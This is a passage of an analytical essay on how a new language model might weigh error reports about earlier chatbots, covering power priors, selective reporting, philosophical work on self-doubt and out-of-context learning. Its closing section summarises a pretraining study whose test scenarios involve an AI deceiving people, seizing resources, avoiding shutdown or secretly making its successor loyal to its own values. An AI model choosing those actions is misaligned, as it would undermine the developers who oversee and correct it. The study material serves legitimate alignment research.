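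To include the predecessor, Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000 what they called the power prior. The probability of the old results, if the error rate is θ, is proportional to θ³⁰⁰ × (1 − θ)⁷⁰⁰. The power prior raises this to a power a between 0 and 1, which gives θ³⁰⁰ᵃ × (1 − θ)⁷⁰⁰ᵃ. That is what one would get from 300a errors in 1,000a questions, so a is the fraction of the old record that counts. As *The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data* (2021) explains, a = 0 discards the old data and a = 1 gives an old case as much weight as a new one. In the example,

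estimated error rate = (1 + 300a + 5) ÷ (2 + 1,000a + 50)

| a | The old record counts as | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 errors in 1,000 | 306 ÷ 1,052, about 29% |
| 0.05 | 15 errors in 50 | 21 ÷ 102, about 21% |
| 0 | nothing | 6 ÷ 52, about 12% |

At a = 0.05 the two records have equal weight, and the estimate is about halfway between 30% and 10%. At a = 0 the estimate is 12% rather than 10% because the uniform prior adds an imaginary error.

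The choice of a also affects how certain the result looks. With a = 0, the new version's error rate has a 95% probability of lying between roughly 4% and 21%. With a = 1, that range narrows to between 26% and 32%, far above the test result of 10%. If the new version erred 30% of the time, it would make about 15 errors in 50 questions, and it would make 5 or fewer in less than one in a thousand such tests. So in this example full weight is hard to justify, even without knowing anything about the two systems.

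More testing makes most choices of a matter less. If the new version erred 100 times in 1,000, the estimate would be 10% at a = 0 and 11% at a = 0.05. At a = 1 it would still be 20%, because the 1,000 old questions would count as much as the 1,000 new ones.

### What could justify a value of a

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived the value of a that gives the best predictions of the new data on average. When the unknown is a single error rate, the formula is

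a = 1 ÷ (1 + 2ND)

where N is the number of old cases and D measures how far apart the two true error rates are. If the old rate is p and the new one is q, then D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). When the rates are equal, D is 0 and a is 1, so the old record should count in full.

Small differences between the old and new error rates reduce the weight *a* quickly. With 1,000 old cases and an old rate of 30%, *a* is about 0.67 if the new rate is 29%, and about 0.05, the middle value in the table, if the new rate is 24%. If the new rate is 10%, *a* is about 0.003, so the old record counts as roughly three questions.

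Collecting more old data doesn't help much if the two models' error rates differ. However many questions the predecessor answered, its record is worth at most 1 ÷ 2D new cases, which is about 53 for error rates of 30% and 24%.

The calculation is circular, since D depends on the new version's true error rate, which the calculation is meant to find. But Reznik shows that using twice the best value of a makes predictions only slightly worse, so an order-of-magnitude guess at D is enough. Past differences between versions are one source for such a guess.

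If the five exact steps in the table of hallucination rates are treated as true rates, the formula limits an old record to the equivalent of about 25 new cases for each of the two rises. The limit is about 5 cases for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, and between 1 and 2 for the largest falls, from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 3.1 and from Sol to Astra. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that the test has 6,000 questions, so one model's results on all of them would have been worth at most about 25 new questions put to its successor. These limits are rough, because Reznik's derivation is most accurate when the borrowed record is large, and five steps among well-known models are a small sample. They still suggest that 0.05 is generous for a record of 1,000 cases.

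Another approach is to estimate a from the data by treating it as a second unknown with its own prior, but this has an odd flaw. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) proved, for a broad class of models, that as data accumulate, the estimate of a goes to zero if the old and new data differ at all, but doesn't go to one if they agree perfectly. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) found much the same for counts of errors and successes. Reznik defends the first half of this result, because the best a does shrink towards zero as an old record grows, while the number of cases that record is worth settles at the limit. The failure to reach one is a loss, but it may rarely matter for language models, since two versions are unlikely to have identical error rates.

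When there are records from several predecessors, the spread of their error rates helps in choosing *a*. Chen and Ibrahim showed in 2006 that *a* corresponds to a measure of how much true rates vary from one dataset to the next, as *ANPP* (2024) recounts. A high *a* would be reasonable for a developer's seventh version if the previous six had error rates within a point of each other, but not if their rates were as scattered as those in the table.

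Knowing what changed between versions could also justify a value of a. Zhao lists the parts of the system being assessed, including weights, system prompt, retrieval, filters and routing, and warns that changing any of them may make earlier evidence less relevant. A new version with the same weights and tools and a slightly reworded system prompt should presumably get a high a, while one with new pretraining, new post-training and a search tool should get a low one. But GPT-6 Luna's October change of style also brought more factual errors, so a change described as modest may still affect the error rate.

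The questions have to match as well. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was better than every earlier model at admitting that it had no tool for running code or reading a file, but it scored slightly below Opus 4.7, within the margin of error, when a prompt mentioned an attachment that wasn't there. Using one value of a for "hallucination" would mean treating these two failures as the same.

### Software thought to be better than its predecessor

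The power prior treats the old record as weak evidence that the new rate is similar. People often have a more specific belief, that the new version is at least as good as the old one. Engineers may believe this when a nuclear plant replaces the software that shuts down its reactor. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how much such a belief can add to confidence in the new system.

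Suppose an assessor has confidence c that the new system is no more likely to fail than the old one, whose failure probability is known to be p. Before any tests of the new system, its expected failure probability could be as high as 1 − c(1 − p). In this worst case, the new system fails at rate p with probability c and fails every time with probability 1 − c. The calculation allows for certain failure because it assumes nothing about how much worse than the old system the new one might be.

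The predecessor in the example has p = 30%. With c = 1, meaning certainty that the new version is no worse, the worst case is also 30%, which doesn't support a claim that the new version is any better. With c = 0.9 the worst case is 37%, and with c = 0.6 it is 58%. These bounds are much too high as estimates, because a chatbot that is wrong every time would never reach the public. Littlewood and colleagues themselves say such results can be too conservative to be useful.

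Failure-free tests of the new system quickly lower its worst-case expected failure rate. In one example, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in a thousand demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case expected failure rate is 11% before testing, 0.5% after ten tests without a failure, and about 0.1% after a thousand. It never falls below 0.1%, however many tests the system passes, unless the assessor can also estimate how likely the old system was to fail much less often than once in a thousand demands.

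Their most surprising result concerns an assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one, and so uses beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one. After successful tests, this makes predictions too optimistic, even though it seems cautious. In another of their examples, the worst-case expected failure rate after 100,000 tests without a failure is about 26 per million demands, while reusing the old system's prior gives about 9 per million.

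A bad system would soon fail a test. If the new system might be as bad as the old one could have been, a long run of successes rules that out and leaves mostly excellent systems. But an improved system might be only moderately unreliable, and a system like that can also pass many tests, so the same successes are weaker evidence that it is excellent.

For language models, the harder problem is justifying c. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that programmers trying to fix bugs make a system better more often than worse, so c should be above 0.5 and an assessor could cautiously use 0.5. But new versions of a language model usually involve much more than bug fixes, and only three of the five exact steps in the table were improvements. Their main example also assumes that the new system does the same job in the same surroundings. They mention that engineers reused the Ariane IV rocket's guidance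 platform in Ariane V because they mistakenly believed the new rocket would be no harder on it. Chatbot users, however, keep bringing new jobs, some of them because the last version did well.

### Failures without successes

All these methods need data on both errors and successes, but most text about chatbots' mistakes gives only the errors. The legal tracker that Voss cites counts court cases with fabricated citations, but nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI and checked without finding anything wrong.

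Leaving out the predecessor's correct answers inflates the new version's estimated error rate, and discounting doesn't fix this. Suppose published reports include the predecessor's 300 errors but omit its 700 correct answers. At a = 1, the estimate for the new version becomes 306 ÷ 352, or 87%, instead of 29%. At a = 0.05, it becomes 21 ÷ 67, or 31%, instead of 21%. A smaller a gives the faulty record less weight, but that record still contains only errors.

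Suppose a chatbot gets one in a hundred answers wrong, and people write about one in a thousand of its wrong answers but only one in a million of its correct ones. About 91% of the answers people write about will be wrong. If a later version errs a tenth as often, with the same reporting rates, about 50% of the answers people write about will still be wrong. A reader could in principle correct for this selective reporting and estimate the error rate, but would need to know how often people report each kind of answer, and nobody has published those rates for chatbots.

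Counting the different kinds of failure is no substitute for measuring the error rate. Zhao cites Edward Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each show up only once in 5,000 years of running, on average. By Zhao's arithmetic, removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that showed up every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, a chatbot that has failed in many different ways may still fail rarely.

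Careful tests can have a similar bias. Anthropic built its set of prompts about missing tools from cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had hallucinated, and it warns that Opus 4.6 will look worse on them as a result. Choosing prompts this way makes the test harder for later models, which helps in improving them, but the Opus 4.6 result can't be used to estimate how often it hallucinated for ordinary users.

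### A thousand articles about one incident

*Mata v. Avianca* is one incident, although thousands of texts may mention it. If a reader counted a thousand articles about it as a thousand separate errors and added them to the new version's 5 errors in 50, the estimated error rate would rise from 12% to 96%. Counting the incident once raises the estimate to 13%, and even that ignores the fact that a different system made the error.

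Statisticians correct for repetition with an effective sample size. If n observations have an average correlation of r with each other, for the purpose of estimating a rate they are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Articles about the same incident have a correlation of 1, because they all report the same failure, so a thousand of them are worth one. Lower correlations also matter a lot. At r = 0.01, a thousand observations are worth about 91. Zhao makes the same point about tests of language models, in which questions may share a user, a conversation or a source document. The six invented decisions in *Mata* are an example, because Schwartz got them from one chatbot while pressing it for more support for one argument. They are closer to one observation than to six.

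Measured rates get repeated too. The articles from karozieminski and bb.lv both give 86% for GPT-5.5, but that figure is one result from one test. Finding it on fifty pages would be better evidence that Artificial Analysis had published it, but not that it was accurate.

Reports that copy one another can also share a mistake. The news item with the figures for Gemini 3 Pro Preview defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. That definition can't be right, because the item gives an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which add up to 142%. The test itself leaves correct answers out of the total, so the model's wrong answers were 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all responses. A writer who relied on the news item would report more than twice as many errors as there were, and anyone who copied that writer would too.

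The court cases in the tracker are mostly separate incidents, so they have much less of this fault. They would still be a poor basis for an error rate, because the tracker includes only filings that contain something fabricated.

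## What to do with a warning that may concern another system

A predecessor's error rate usually deserves a little weight, and a reader who knows which system the rate describes can use the discounting formula to set that weight. Many warnings don't include that information, so the reader has to decide how much to doubt an answer without knowing whether the warning is about the system that produced it.

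### False, irrelevant, outdated or misleading

Suppose a model has correctly told the airline passenger that the time limit is two years, but has also learned something discouraging from a report about chatbots' errors. The report could mislead the model in four ways.

The report could be false. A journalist might misread a test in which this version got 90% of questions about treaty deadlines right, and write that it gets 90% wrong. The news item that misdefined the hallucination rate is a real example of this sort of mistake.

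It could be true but irrelevant, like an accurate finding that this version miscounts people in photographs.

The warning could be outdated. "ChatGPT invents court cases" was a fair description of the product in early 2023, but OpenAI has since replaced the weights and added a search tool. For a model reading that warning, whether it is outdated or irrelevant depends on what "I" refers to. It is outdated if "I" refers to the product called ChatGPT, but irrelevant if "I" refers only to a set of weights from 2026, which the warning never described.

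Finally, a report can be true, relevant and current, and still be misleading. Suppose a careful test of this version, in this set-up, found that it gets 60% of questions about treaty deadlines wrong. That would be a good reason to doubt its answer of "two years", even though that answer is correct. Christensen's *Rationality for the Self-Aware* uses the term "misleading evidence" for evidence that rationally supports a false belief.

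A reader who knew a report's fault could correct a false report, ignore an irrelevant one and discount an outdated one. A misleading report contains nothing to correct, so the only remedy is better evidence about the question itself, such as the text of the treaty.

### A bulletin about an older oxygen system

In another version of the example, Aisha, the pilot whose altitude made her doubt a correct fuel calculation, has an oxygen system. She again correctly calculates that she has enough fuel. Then she finds a safety bulletin in the cockpit reporting that the oxygen system fails without any alarm on 40% of flights at her altitude. She knows that pilots reach the right conclusion about their fuel 99% of the time with oxygen and 50% of the time without it. The bulletin is accurate, but it concerns an earlier model of the oxygen system, and hers is working.

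Her copy of the bulletin may have lost its cover, so she can't find out which model it concerns. The cover may be there with the model number on it, but she hasn't looked at it. Or she may have read the cover and know that the bulletin isn't about her system.

If the cover is missing and she takes the bulletin at face value, the chance that a pilot in her position is right about the fuel is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.99, or about 79%. Philosophers disagree about how that number should affect her belief.

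On the defeat view, the bulletin takes away her justification for being 99% confident, and she should drop to about 79%. Setting out over the Pacific as if she had never seen the bulletin does seem reckless. But the gauges still show what they showed before, so this view requires her to set aside good evidence.

Christensen defends a view of this kind but accepts that it has a drawback. In one of his examples, a pilot called Amelia reads two facts in a note from a reliable friend: Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't, and either Kayla was born in May or both Layla and Lola were. Amelia correctly works out that Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia. She should now be less confident in her conclusion, but she has no new reason to doubt the two facts, so she ends up less confident in the conclusion than in the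 facts that guarantee it. Christensen thinks this is her best option but still rationally imperfect.

On the right-reasons view, Aisha should keep her belief, because the readings support it and she calculated correctly. The philosopher Michael Titelbaum defends a similar position. He argues that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires of them, so if the bulletin makes Aisha think her belief is irrational, she is wrong to think so. Critics find this dogmatic, because a hypoxic pilot who had miscalculated would feel just as sure of herself and couldn't tell that she wasn't entitled to keep her belief.

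On level-splitting views, Aisha should be 99% confident that she has enough fuel, because the gauges support that, and should also accept a one-in-five chance that she has reasoned to the wrong conclusion. In stronger cases, a person could believe something while believing that the belief is irrational, which philosophers call epistemic akrasia. Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*, argues that this combination can be permissible. Evidence can mislead people about what it supports, so a person who follows it faithfully may end up with beliefs that clash. Lasonen-Aarnio explains why something still seems wrong by evaluating the belief and the person separately. The belief may fit the evidence perfectly while the person shows a bad disposition, in this case a tendency to carry on despite conspicuous reasons to stop.

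### Reading the cover

None of these views gives Aisha a reason to leave a cover unread. If she reads it and finds an older model's number, she gains what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, which is information that removes the support a piece of evidence gave a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a wall that looks red. Someone who learns that a red light is shining on the wall loses their reason to think it's red, but hasn't learned that it isn't red. Similarly, Aisha loses her reason to think her oxygen has a 40% chance of failing, but she hasn't learned that it's working.

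The Encyclopedia follows the philosopher Richard Feldman in distinguishing the red light's effect from the bulletin's. Someone who learns about the red light can see that it was sensible to trust the look of the wall until then. But the bulletin made Aisha wonder whether the gauges had ever supported her conclusion and whether she had read them properly. The cover undercuts this higher-order evidence, so her original calculation can count again.

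How much the warning counts depends on what she knows about the two models. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the manufacturer left the fault in, she should put the chance of her oxygen failing at 10%, and her confidence about the fuel should be about 94%. If she knows that the manufacturer fixed the fault, her confidence can return to 99%. If she knows that the new model is the old one with a new label, her confidence should stay at 79%, and the cover makes no difference. The argument in which a chatbot applies old error reports to itself also depends on how similar the old and new systems are, since its third premise was that members of a kind err at similar rates.

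The pilot who has a cover but hasn't read it is harder to judge. If her evidence is only what she is aware of, she is in the same position as the pilot with no cover until she looks. If it includes what she could learn by turning over the booklet, she already has a reason to discount the bulletin and is failing to use it. Either way, she should look before doing anything drastic. If she turned back to the airport without looking, she could fairly blame herself, whereas the pilot with no cover would just have been unlucky for doing the same.

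### Which pilot a language model resembles

Many texts about chatbots' errors indicate which system they concern or what date they apply to. Judge Castel's opinion is from 2023 and names ChatGPT, though not the version. Artificial Analysis lists hallucination rates by model, and the legal tracker gives the month for its total. This suggests that a model that becomes less confident in its answers because of such texts has often overlooked information about which systems they cover. Stock warnings such as "AI makes mistakes" are an exception. They give neither a date nor a model name, so someone who has learned only that sentence can't tell from it which systems it concerns.

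Models often misidentify themselves, so the model name in a report may not help a model tell whether the report is about it. But a model can discount an error rate it learned in pretraining without knowing its own name, because the pretraining data was collected before anyone could test the finished model. This means that even the undated reports in that data are about other systems. The model would have to be sure, however, that the claim came from pretraining and not from later training or the current conversation.

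The main weakness of the comparison with the unread cover is that Aisha can pick up the bulletin again, but a model can't reopen a document from its pretraining while it answers a question. It may have kept the claim and lost the date, as people often remember a rumour and forget who told them.

Researchers could test this by asking a model how likely its answer about the treaty is to be wrong, and then, in a fresh conversation, asking it which systems and years the reports of invented court cases concern before repeating the first question. If the model identifies the systems and years correctly and then doubts its answer less, it already had the information but hadn't used it. If it can't identify them, it lacks that information. If it identifies them correctly but doubts its answer as much as before, the doubt probably never depended on those reports.

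### Trusting, inferring and repeating

It is tempting to say that a model which doubts itself in this way is deferring to what it has read. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a precise account of what complete deference to somebody would involve. If he treats his local weather forecaster as an expert, then on learning that her probability of rain is 60%, he makes his own 60% too. In symbols,

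P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H)

where P is his probability function, P′ is hers, and H is any claim about the weather. Elga points out that this is deference in two respects. He defers to her information, because he assumes that she knows everything relevant that he knows, and to her judgement, because he trusts her to draw the right conclusions from it.

The two can come apart. If Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds, he knows something important that the forecaster doesn't. He can still trust her judgement, but he should now ask what she would think if she knew about the seeding. He calls this treating her as a guru:

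P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X)

where X is the extra information that he has and she lacks.

Someone writing about chatbots in 2023 might have judged that a chatbot's answer about a treaty was 30% likely to be wrong. A model that treated this writer as an expert would use 30% for its own answer. A model that treated the writer as a guru would use the probability the same person would have given for a chatbot released in late 2026 with a search tool. The second approach is better because it lets the model rely on the writer's judgement while allowing for the fact that the writer had never seen a system like it. That probability is hard to work out, but it is unlikely to be exactly 30%.

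A warning can also affect someone's belief without their trusting anyone else's judgement of the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes an eyewitness who is confident that the murderer is number three in the line-up, then learns from research that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially under stress. The researchers have no opinion about number three. The witness is inferring something about one identification from a statistic about many, so it matters whether this identification resembles the ones in the research.

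A model may also write "AI systems often invent legal rules" after a legal answer simply because sentences like that often followed such answers in its training, without trusting the writer or inferring anything from a statistic. The three explanations make different predictions. If the model's doubt rests on trust in the writer, evidence that the writer was a poor judge of chatbots should reduce it. If the doubt rests on the statistic, evidence that the statistic came from a very different system should reduce it. If the model adds the sentence out of habit, it might keep doing so despite both kinds of evidence.

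"Deference" is therefore a poor word for most of these cases. Castel found that one chatbot had invented six court decisions. He expressed no view about what another chatbot would say about time limits in 2026, so his findings offer nothing to defer to on that question. The word would suit a model that withdrew an answer because a competent reviewer had read it and called it doubtful.

### The model that nobody could correct

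If a developer trained a model to recognize that reports of errors concern older systems, the model might apply the lesson to every such report in its pretraining data. It would be right about which system each report concerned. But later versions could do the same, even if they had inherited all their predecessors' faults. People could document a fault for ten years without any version treating the reports as evidence about itself.

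Elga's argument about horse races shows how bad the reasoning can get. Two friends who think they are equally good judges watch a long series of races between two horses, often disagree about which horse won, and never see the official results. If one of them is entitled to be 70% confident that he is right whenever they disagree, then after a hundred disagreements he should expect to have been right in about seventy, and he should be extremely confident that he is the better judge. This is absurd, because he has only compared his friend's verdicts with his own. Philosophers call this way of gaining confidence bootstrapping. Elga concludes that when the friends disagree, each should think the two of them equally likely to be right.

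A model could bootstrap in the same way. Suppose it answers a thousand legal questions, sees a warning with each one, and concludes each time that the warning must be about an older system because its own answer is correct. It would then have counted a thousand warnings as not applying to it, although nobody had checked any of its answers.

Christensen proposes a principle called Independence to rule this out. In his main example, Amelia calculates that she has enough fuel and then, like Aisha in the original case, notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia. She could argue that hypoxia hasn't affected her calculation, because the readings show she has enough fuel and that is what she calculated. But she would be relying on the arithmetic that hypoxia may have impaired. Roughly, Independence requires her to judge how reliable her thinking is without using the reasoning that the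 evidence gives her reason to doubt.

A reader should discount a warning about AI only on grounds that don't depend on the answer in question or the reasoning behind it. A model can argue "my answer is right, so this warning isn't about me" whether its answer is right or wrong, so dismissing a warning this way is no evidence that the answer is right. If the question is whether a treaty allows two years or three, the reader can consider the date on the report, the name of the system in it, and whether that system could look things up, because none of these depends on the answer.

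The condition still lets the model consider some facts about how it reached its answer. Elga lets people take account of the circumstances of a disagreement, such as how much coffee each person has drunk or whether the sum involves carrying a lot of ones. If two friends split the bill for a modest dinner and one gets $28 and the other $280, the first can reasonably think the second is more likely to be wrong, because answers that seem insane usually are wrong. A model could similarly take account of having looked the limit up before answering. It could also take account of a strong signal of confidence, if somebody had checked how often such signals accompany right answers.

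The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts critics' objection that Independence doesn't make clear exactly what a person must set aside. The principle's wording also matters for a new model. On one wording, people must lose confidence unless they have good independent reason to trust their thinking. A new model has no record of its own, so it would have to doubt nearly everything it says. On another wording, people must lose confidence only if they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Christensen and the philosopher Katia Vavova argue that the first wording leads to scepticism and the second doesn't. The second also gives the new model the more manageable task of judging whether its predecessor's errors are a good enough reason to think it is making the same ones.

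Independence alone doesn't stop a model from dismissing every old report, because a report's age has nothing to do with the answer in question. But an old date shows only that the report is about a different model from the one reading it. It doesn't show whether the fault remains, just as the cover didn't show whether Aisha's oxygen was working. A model that discards reports of old failures because of their age must also discard reports of old successes, which leaves it uncertain how reliable it is. It also can't use age to dismiss a test of its own version.

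A warning can reasonably lower a reader's confidence only so far. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish news that a faculty is unreliable (it doesn't track the truth very well) from news that it is anti-reliable (it tends to produce false beliefs). They argue that the two call for very different responses, and they prove bounds on how mistaken people can reasonably think they are about a subject.

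A yes-or-no question shows why there might be such a bound. Suppose a model answers yes to "Is the limit two years?" and wrongly takes GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% to be the chance that this answer is wrong. It should then switch to no. If it applied the 86% to its new answer too, it would have to switch back, and it would never settle. Anyone who thinks their answer to a yes-or-no question is probably wrong should give the other answer, so a sincere "yes, but I'm probably wrong" makes little sense. This problem doesn't arise when there are many possible answers, because "two years" could be only 30% likely and still be the best guess.

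Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, disagrees with Egan and Elga about people. He describes cases in which real agents become more rational by thinking of themselves as anti-experts (people who tend to be wrong about some subject). Even if he is right, a hallucination rate that leaves out all the correct answers doesn't justify anyone in thinking this of themselves.

### When a doubt should lead to a check

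Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that an AI agent can accept a warning about its reasoning and still believe its conclusion, whereas the reader in all these cases seems to have to choose between keeping an answer and giving it up. In Agolli's example, an agent examines the code of a widely used software library and correctly concludes, by sound reasoning, that one of its functions has a security hole. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one usually turn out to be defective, but doesn't identify a particular error. The warning is wrong in this case. The agent's self-assessment, Agolli's term for the part that judges its own reasoning, accepts the warning, but the agent still believes that the security hole exists.

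Many people would want to build the agent to withdraw any conclusion its self-assessment rejects. Agolli thinks the best defence of this veto is the practical one that most warnings are right, and the agent can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones well enough to do better than it would by always giving way. Agolli calls the second premise No Discrimination.

That could be false of some artificial agents. An agent might have an internal signal that is usually present when its reasoning is sound, and this signal might affect which conclusions it keeps even though the agent can't use it when assessing itself. Agolli imagines a thousand conclusions that have drawn warnings, 900 from bad reasoning and 100 from good. Keeping a sound conclusion gains a point, keeping an unsound one loses a point, and giving up a conclusion scores nothing. The signal is present in 95% of the sound cases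 and 5% of the unsound ones, so an agent that follows it keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones and scores 50.

Agolli's evaluator has a good record for warnings of this kind. Suppose instead that its record comes from an older agent, and that only 30% of its warnings are right about the new one. The first column below gives Agolli's scores, and the second gives the scores for this outdated evaluator under the same rules.

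| What the agent does with the 1,000 conclusions | Warnings right 90% of the time | Warnings right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gives them all up | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps them all | −800 | +400 |
| Keeps those with the signal | +50 | +650 |

An agent with no signal would do better to ignore the outdated evaluator's warnings than to obey them. But it would need to know that the figure was 30%, not 90%, and it could learn that only from checked results for the new agent.

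An agent that follows its signal will sometimes keep conclusions that its self-assessment rejects. To work out which is right in those cases, Agolli gives the self-assessment a clue of its own, such as a quick check of the disputed reasoning. With this clue, the self-assessment judges 920 of the 1,000 cases correctly, but it is wrong in 57 of the 101 cases where it rejects a conclusion that the agent keeps. A veto would apply only in those 101 cases, and it would lower the score from 50 to 37. The self-assessment's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it should have a veto.

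An agent shouldn't always override its self-assessment. In another of Agolli's examples, an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries have the same identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. Its self-assessment correctly flags a problem with the conclusion, but the agent keeps it anyway. Nobody could distinguish this agent from the one that was right about the security hole based on the disagreement alone.

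Under Agolli's proposal, Comparative Authority, a negative self-assessment justifies re-examining a conclusion. It justifies withdrawing the conclusion only if there is evidence that withdrawing conclusions on this basis improves the agent's ability to tell good reasoning from bad. Suppose the agent gains a point for reporting a sound conclusion to other investigators and loses a point for reporting an unsound one, and that each check subtracts 0.2 points and always catches unsound reasoning. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked scores 13 points, while checking them first scores 36.8. Checking the 39 undisputed conclusions would lower their score from 37 to 30.2. So the agent should keep all 140 conclusions and check only the disputed ones before reporting them.

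The argument shows that an agent of this kind is possible, but not that anyone has built one. Agolli cites work by Orgad and colleagues in which a classifier read a model's internal states to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The classifier scored 0.85, while asking the model itself scored 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is evidence that a model can contain information about its errors that it doesn't report. But the classifier was tested on whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound, and bad reasoning can lead to a true conclusion. Agolli acknowledges that no study has yet measured the signal the argument needs.

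The proposal fits the treaty answer well in one respect. A doubt can justify looking up the time limit without being a reason to stop believing that it is two years. A model with a search tool could look it up itself instead of leaving that to the passenger.

It also fits less well because a stock warning doesn't show which answers need checking. In Agolli's example, checking helps because the self-assessment separates 101 disputed conclusions, 44 of which are unsound, from 39 others, only one of which is unsound. "AI makes mistakes" applies equally to every answer. An agent that checked all 140 conclusions because of that warning would score 67, which is better than the 50 for checking none but worse than the 73.8 for checking only the disputed ones.

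Checking everything is worthwhile in that example only because nearly a third of the 140 conclusions are unsound. If only 2% were unsound, a check that deducts 0.2 points would be worthwhile only if a wrong report deducted more than ten points. A loss that large is plausible for a court filing but less so for a pub quiz.

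## Whether text about AI changes the models trained on it

Old reports of chatbots' errors can mislead a new model only if learning from them changes what the model does. Its behavior could change in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

A model could imitate the chatbots in its training text. It might invent a case when asked about the Montreal Convention because chatbots in that text invent cases. It could also describe itself as error-prone while its legal answers stayed as good as before. Or it could still answer that a passenger has two years to sue, but put its chance of being right at 60% instead of 95%.

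Researchers could detect imitation by measuring the model's error rate, and the self-description by asking the model how reliable it is. To detect lost confidence, they would have to compare the probabilities that different models assign to the same answer. A model could show any one of these effects without the others, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest.

### Learning from a description

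All three effects would be cases of out-of-context learning, in which a model acts on statements from its training that don't appear in the current conversation. Berglund and colleagues demonstrated this in *Taken out of context* (2023) by training a language model on many paraphrases of the statement "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. The training had included no examples of German answers, according to the summary in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026).

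In that experiment the researchers told the model which chatbot to be. A model trained on reports of chatbots' errors usually gets no such instruction, so it would have to infer that a description applies to it. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether models can make this inference. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini further training on descriptions of three made-up chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels, and Albatross says only "yes" or "no" and always picks the wrong one. They then put examples of one chatbot's answers into a conversation, as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

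After one or more German answers, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. With no examples at all it had done so 49% of the time, which is striking in itself. Training on descriptions of three chatbots was enough to make the model take one of their names in about half its answers. (The descriptions came as an assistant's replies to a user, which may have encouraged this.)

GPT-4o didn't reliably recognise Axolotl or Albatross, and GPT-4o mini didn't reliably recognise any of the chatbots. The failure with Albatross is the most relevant because Albatross is always wrong, which makes it the most similar to the chatbots in news reports. The models were better at describing the right habit than at giving the right name.

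In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels. A copy that had learned the description of Axolotl averaged 50% such words after four rounds, while a copy without the description needed all seven. If errors worked the same way, text about careless chatbots might have little effect on its own but help a model learn carelessness faster if post-training happened to reward it. That is a guess based on one odd habit in one model, and GPT-4o mini showed no such difference.

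The same paper cites several studies in which models struggled to chain together separate facts from their training. Getting from "chatbots invent cases" to "my answer is probably wrong" requires a chain of this kind. So if a model answers without writing out its reasoning, any doubt it has picked up from its training text is more likely to be an association than an inference.

### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

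Those experiments gave extra training to finished models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead varied the text about AI in pretraining itself, which is much more expensive. Their models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model learned from 500 billion tokens, or word-sized pieces of text, from the web. A shorter stage called midtraining then added 50 billion tokens, much of it longer or higher-quality text.

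The researchers trained one model on this collection unchanged. For another, they used a blocklist to remove documents that contained terms such as "OpenAI" or "LLM", or that mentioned an AI or a robot together with a word such as "dangerous" or "deceives". The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating unflagged documents. They trained two more models on the full collection plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a difficult choice. The AI always chooses badly in one model's documents and always chooses well in the other's.

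The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. One of the actions was misaligned, meaning it involved something like deceiving people, seizing resources or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect spread to them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

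| Text about AI in the training data | Matched scenarios | Held-out scenarios | Matched, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad examples added only in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

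Most of the results from before post-training fit the idea that models act like the AIs described in their training data. Removing the text about AI reduced misaligned choices, and adding good examples reduced them much more, even in the held-out scenarios. But adding bad examples throughout raised the share of misaligned choices by only 6 percentage points in the matched scenarios and made no difference in the held-out ones.

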